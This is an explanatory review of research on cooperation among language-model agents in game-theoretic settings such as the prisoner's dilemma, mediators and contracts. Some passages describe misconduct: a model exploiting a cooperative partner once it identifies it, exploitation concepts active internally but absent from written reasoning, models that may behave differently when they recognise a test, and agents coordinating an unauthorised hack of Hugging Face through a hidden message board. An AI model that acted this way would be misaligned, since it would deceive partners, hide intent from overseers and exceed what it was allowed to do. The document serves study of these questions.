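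When each of the three attitudes started with four agents, cooperative agents took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. Cooperative programs won because they retaliated, much as tit-for-tat did in Axelrod's tournaments. For example, those that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote in response to the most direct prompt always cooperated with each other, but cooperated with aggressive programs in only 2.6% of moves.

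Noise removed most of this advantage. With eight aggressive agents among the twelve, aggressive agents would take over in 67% of runs if attitude made no difference to scores. Without noise, they did worse than this in every combination, and with Claude's directly prompted strategies they took over in only 12% of runs. When 10% of moves flipped at random, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Asking a model to criticise and improve its own strategies also narrowed the earnings gap between aggressive and cooperative programs. These results show which programs succeed, but not which kind a model would write if nobody told it what attitude to take.

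### Changing the rules

Tewolde and colleagues asked whether selfish models would cooperate under better rules. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector
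- a public goods game with three players
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and gain by slightly undercutting each other

The researchers measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. They then simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more. These results average all four games:

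| Rules | Share of the gain | Share after users switch | What an agent relies on instead of its partner's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 7% | 2% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | A partner that comes back and a record of its moves |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | – | A record that follows the partner everywhere |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | – | The same, plus the records of earlier partners |
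| Mediator | 70% | 100% | A third party that makes the moves it has announced |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | Someone who can detect a defection and collect a payment |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although permanent defection is also an equilibrium under each. The large differences therefore come from how well the models handled the rules. The figures after switching also depend on limiting users to six fixed options, which prevented new exploiters from appearing and always-cooperators from spreading by drift.

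#### Repetition and reputation

In the repeated game, the same players met again with δ = 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. With these payoffs, both grim trigger and tit-for-tat deter defection when δ is at least 1/2, so δ was well above the level needed to sustain cooperation. When the models explained their moves, they mostly cited their own points and often mentioned how they would influence their partner's next move.

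Under reputation, agents met a new partner every round and saw a record of what that partner had recently done to others. If the forecasting agent cheats one carrier, the next carrier can see that it cheated and defect. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains 1 point. At δ = 0.8, an agent expects four more rounds, and it loses at least 1 point in each if its later partners all defect on it.

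A simple record doesn't show why an agent defected. If the next carrier defects to punish the forecasting agent, a later partner will see that defection but can't tell that the carrier was punishing a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues' longer record solves this in theory by also showing what the carrier's partner had done before. In practice, the models did worse with the longer record. Under both versions, they defected 80% to 100% of the time on a partner whose last move was a defection. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

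In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini made the uncooperative choice at least half the time. After such a start, agents that punish every defection have little chance to return to cooperation.

#### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that moves for any agent that chooses to delegate to it instead of making its own move. The mediator announces its whole plan in advance. For example, it could promise to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone.

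If the forecasting agent delegates, the routing agent gets 2 points by delegating too. If the routing agent plays for itself instead, the mediator defects on it, and it gets at most 1. If only the routing agent delegates, the mediator defects on its behalf, which is what a selfish agent would have done. Delegating is therefore never worse for the routing agent than defecting, and sometimes it is better. This works like CliqueBot among copies, except that the agents have to trust the mediator's code instead of reading each other's.

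The models wrote the plans themselves and voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposals made delegating an equilibrium. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the mediator that won the vote. This is the main reason mediation did worse than contracts at first.

A mediator also has to be able to make the agents' moves for them. This is easy when cooperating means sending a payment, but for the freight company and the retailer, the mediator would have to produce the forecast and the delivery plan.

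#### Contracts

Under a contract, the players agree on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose that an agent that defects on a cooperator must hand over *t* points. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the routing agent then gets:

| | Forecasting agent cooperates | Forecasting agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Routing agent cooperates** | 2 | *t* |
| **Routing agent defects** | 3 − *t* | 1 |

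The routing agent does better by cooperating when 2 > 3 − *t* if the forecasting agent cooperates, and when *t* > 1 if it defects. Both conditions reduce to *t* > 1, so cooperation dominates above that value. Under the standard payoffs, *t* would have to be above 2. The payment removes the dilemma, so the routing agent doesn't need a second round or any belief about its partner to have a reason to cooperate.

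Contracts can even restrain an agent that gains from its partner's loss. If the routing agent values its own points minus *s* times its partner's, it prefers to cooperate when

*t* > (1 + 2*s*)/(1 + *s*).

The right-hand side is always below 2, so a payment of 2 points is enough no matter how spiteful the agent is. Neither a mediator nor grim trigger can restrain an agent with *s* = 1 or more, because the worst either can impose is mutual defection.

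This agent will refuse to sign the contract when *s* is above 1, because it then prefers mutual defection, worth 1 − *s* to it, to mutual cooperation, worth 2 − 2*s*. A marketplace could require all its members to sign. Otherwise the contract binds only agents that want mutual cooperation, though an agent that refused would reveal something about its goals to the other agent.

Someone must also decide whether an agent defected. Suppose an agent pays *t* whenever an inspector flags its work, and the inspector flags junk with probability *d* and honest work with probability *f*. Defecting still gains 1 point but raises the expected payment by (*d* − *f*)*t*, so *t* must be more than 1/(*d* − *f*) to deter defection. If the inspector catches a quarter of junk forecasts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, the payment must be more than 5 points. If an agent's owner can't pay that much, the contract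 gives the agent little reason not to defect.

The models proposed contracts that made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the partner did, 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% of the time in the public goods game. All players usually approved the winning contract. Contracts worked worst in the trust game, where most models got the terms right only half to two thirds of the time. Acceptance by both sides matters because, according to an earlier result that Tewolde and colleagues cite, the prisoner's dilemma remains unsolved if each player can only promise payments on its own.

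Across the four games, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have gained from full cooperation, while Claude earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude could be too nice under contracts. An agent can therefore keep an enforceable agreement and still do poorly under it.

### What the moves reveal about goals

Models that defect in a one-round game and cooperate under a contract behave as selfish agents should, but this doesn't show that they are selfish, because the researchers had told them to be. A single sentence in the prompt can change a model's apparent goal. Pal and colleagues added nine sentences to their neutral prompt, one at a time. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models defected almost always. With "Be a saint", four always cooperated and Llama played the Forgiver strategy.

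Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switch to defecting always or almost always, even though the original prompt had already said that the reward was the total number of points. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14 points, while always cooperating earns 30. The models in CoopEval had the same instruction and cooperated much of the time in repeated games. Their prompts stated the probability of another round, and most of them could reason before they moved, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter and no explanation. Either difference may have affected the results.

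For the routing agent this is bad news, because published results about a model reveal little about an agent whose instructions are secret.

Even changes that should make no difference can alter a model's play. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in the game by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. An agent that cares only about its payoff should play the same way at every scale. The researchers ran 10,000 ten-round games in five languages with five models, each playing against itself. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the size of the change depended on the language.

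Each agent in these games was also told that it was cooperative or selfish. At the smallest scales, where no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. The payoffs were penalties in a story about a police interrogation, so a model might reasonably have considered things other than the numbers. But it is hard to think of a stable goal that would make a selfish character more cooperative when the penalties are small. A model's cooperation rate at one scale therefore probably reflects something besides its goals.

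### What the reasoning adds

An agent's moves alone also don't show whether it has a hostile goal or a wrong belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied both in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies, with the standard payoffs, and was told there was a 70% chance of another round. The researchers cut off a copy of its written reasoning after each sentence and asked the model which strategy it faced and what it would do.

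The model usually recognised an always-cooperator and then exploited it. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and defected in all 23 that followed. In a typical round of this kind, the probability that it would defect jumped soon after it had settled on the partner's identity, though nothing about the partner had changed. A partner that took the seven cooperative rounds as evidence of good intentions would have been wrong.

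Against tit-for-tat, the model often defected by mistake. At δ = 0.7, cooperating throughout earns an expected 10 points, while defecting throughout earns 7.3. But after a few rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player looks just like an always-defector, and the model increasingly mistook it for one. Reasoning made this worse, lowering the average probability that the model would choose the best move from 71% to 35%. In 95% of the cases where the model ended up misidentifying the other player, it had identified it correctly earlier in the same text. A partner that sees only the defection might conclude that the model wants to exploit it, even though the model would have cooperated if it had had better information.

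Written reasoning can help to separate these cases, but it leaves things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that estimates, from the model's internal activations, which words it is inclined to produce. In one round, the method detected the word "exploit" 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model wrote it. In 74% of all rounds, it detected words for exploitation but none appeared in the text. These results show that the concept was active, but not whether the model was planning to exploit its partner or was worried that the partner would exploit it. The researchers didn't test larger models.

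### Does another prisoner's dilemma help?

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about this game. Pal and colleagues avoided its usual vocabulary but kept Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model may well recognise. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in training data. A model might cooperate because it was trained on books about tit-for-tat that recommend cooperation, and then behave quite differently when it faces the same incentives in a delivery schedule.

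Payne and Alloui-Cros think memory can't explain their results, because the literature contains no matches against these particular language models and random endings made the best move hard to look up. They also found that models reasoned about the opponent and how long the match might last, and that this reasoning affected their moves. This is good evidence that the models weren't replaying remembered games, but weaker evidence that they weren't applying a remembered rule, since "cooperate when the future is long" is what the literature teaches. A trading partner mainly needs to know whether the model will apply the rule when nobody has presented the situation as a game.

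The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more experiments of this kind are unlikely to help. Its case rests on several problems:

- Toy games are too simple to predict behaviour in real dealings, while in complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Models respond to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, and they know the classic games.
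- Current models don't pursue goals consistently, so their cooperation may come from incompetence and give false reassurance.
- Models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

The Foundation would rather measure separate properties, such as altruism, spite, patience and willingness to keep commitments, and work out how each affects how agents interact. It accepts that simulated games can then test these predictions.

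The point about incompetence is weaker than it was. GPT-4o Mini cooperated when its instructions called for defection, and Pal and colleagues found four models that passed up a free gain in the last round. But Gemini 3 Pro defected exactly when retaliation became impossible, and when the rules changed in CoopEval, recent models changed their play in the direction self-interest predicts. Experiments on such models can show how selfish agents respond to a contract, even if they show nothing about what the models would want without instructions.

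The disagreement is partly about which experiments to run, because games can also measure the properties on the Foundation's list if researchers vary the incentives. For example, a mildly spiteful agent needs a higher δ than a selfish one before it cooperates with tit-for-tat. Researchers could tell the two apart by running the same game at several values of δ, but not from a single cooperation rate. Perrault and Wilder did something similar when they made models' decisions public to see which models were protecting a reputation.

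Test recognition is a harder problem. Varying δ doesn't help when an agent with bad intentions knows that someone is comparing the results. Defection in a test at least shows what a model can do, but a model may cooperate only because it knows what the researchers hope to see.

### Agents outside the toy games

Two studies from November 2026 used settings closer to ordinary work. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that required them to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Many of the failures don't look like defection. For example, agents stalled as the teams grew, and requiring agents to read their messages before placing a food order rescued more failed orders than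 rerunning the task did. Two agents with fully compatible goals can still fail to cooperate, and their failure may look like bad faith from outside.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for signs that models care about each other. They used seven settings, where a model might, for instance, help another agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern, and showed more when helping interfered less with its own work. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated models from their own family better than other models. If that carried over to trade, they would resemble the parochial agents in Wang and Wu's model, which cooperate with their own type but not with strangers. Cassel and colleagues call the regard they measured "apparent" because they can't easily tell whether concern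 for the other model caused the behaviour.

The same doubt applies to the most striking case of cooperation so far, which was not a planned experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, over several days. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), each agent had its own task, and METR documented agents that gave up their chance of completing it to help the group. One agent at first questioned whether an experiment was worth ending its run early, but went ahead after others repeatedly urged it to.

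Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for the routing agent's sacrifice. Training may have made the agent so agreeable that it gave in to pressure, it may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing, or its developers may have trained it in groups and rewarded shared success. Each leads to a different prediction. If the agent was too agreeable, it would probably make the same sacrifice for a stranger's agent that asked often enough. An agent trained for its group's success would have no reason to make that sacrifice for a stranger, and might take part in cheating one.
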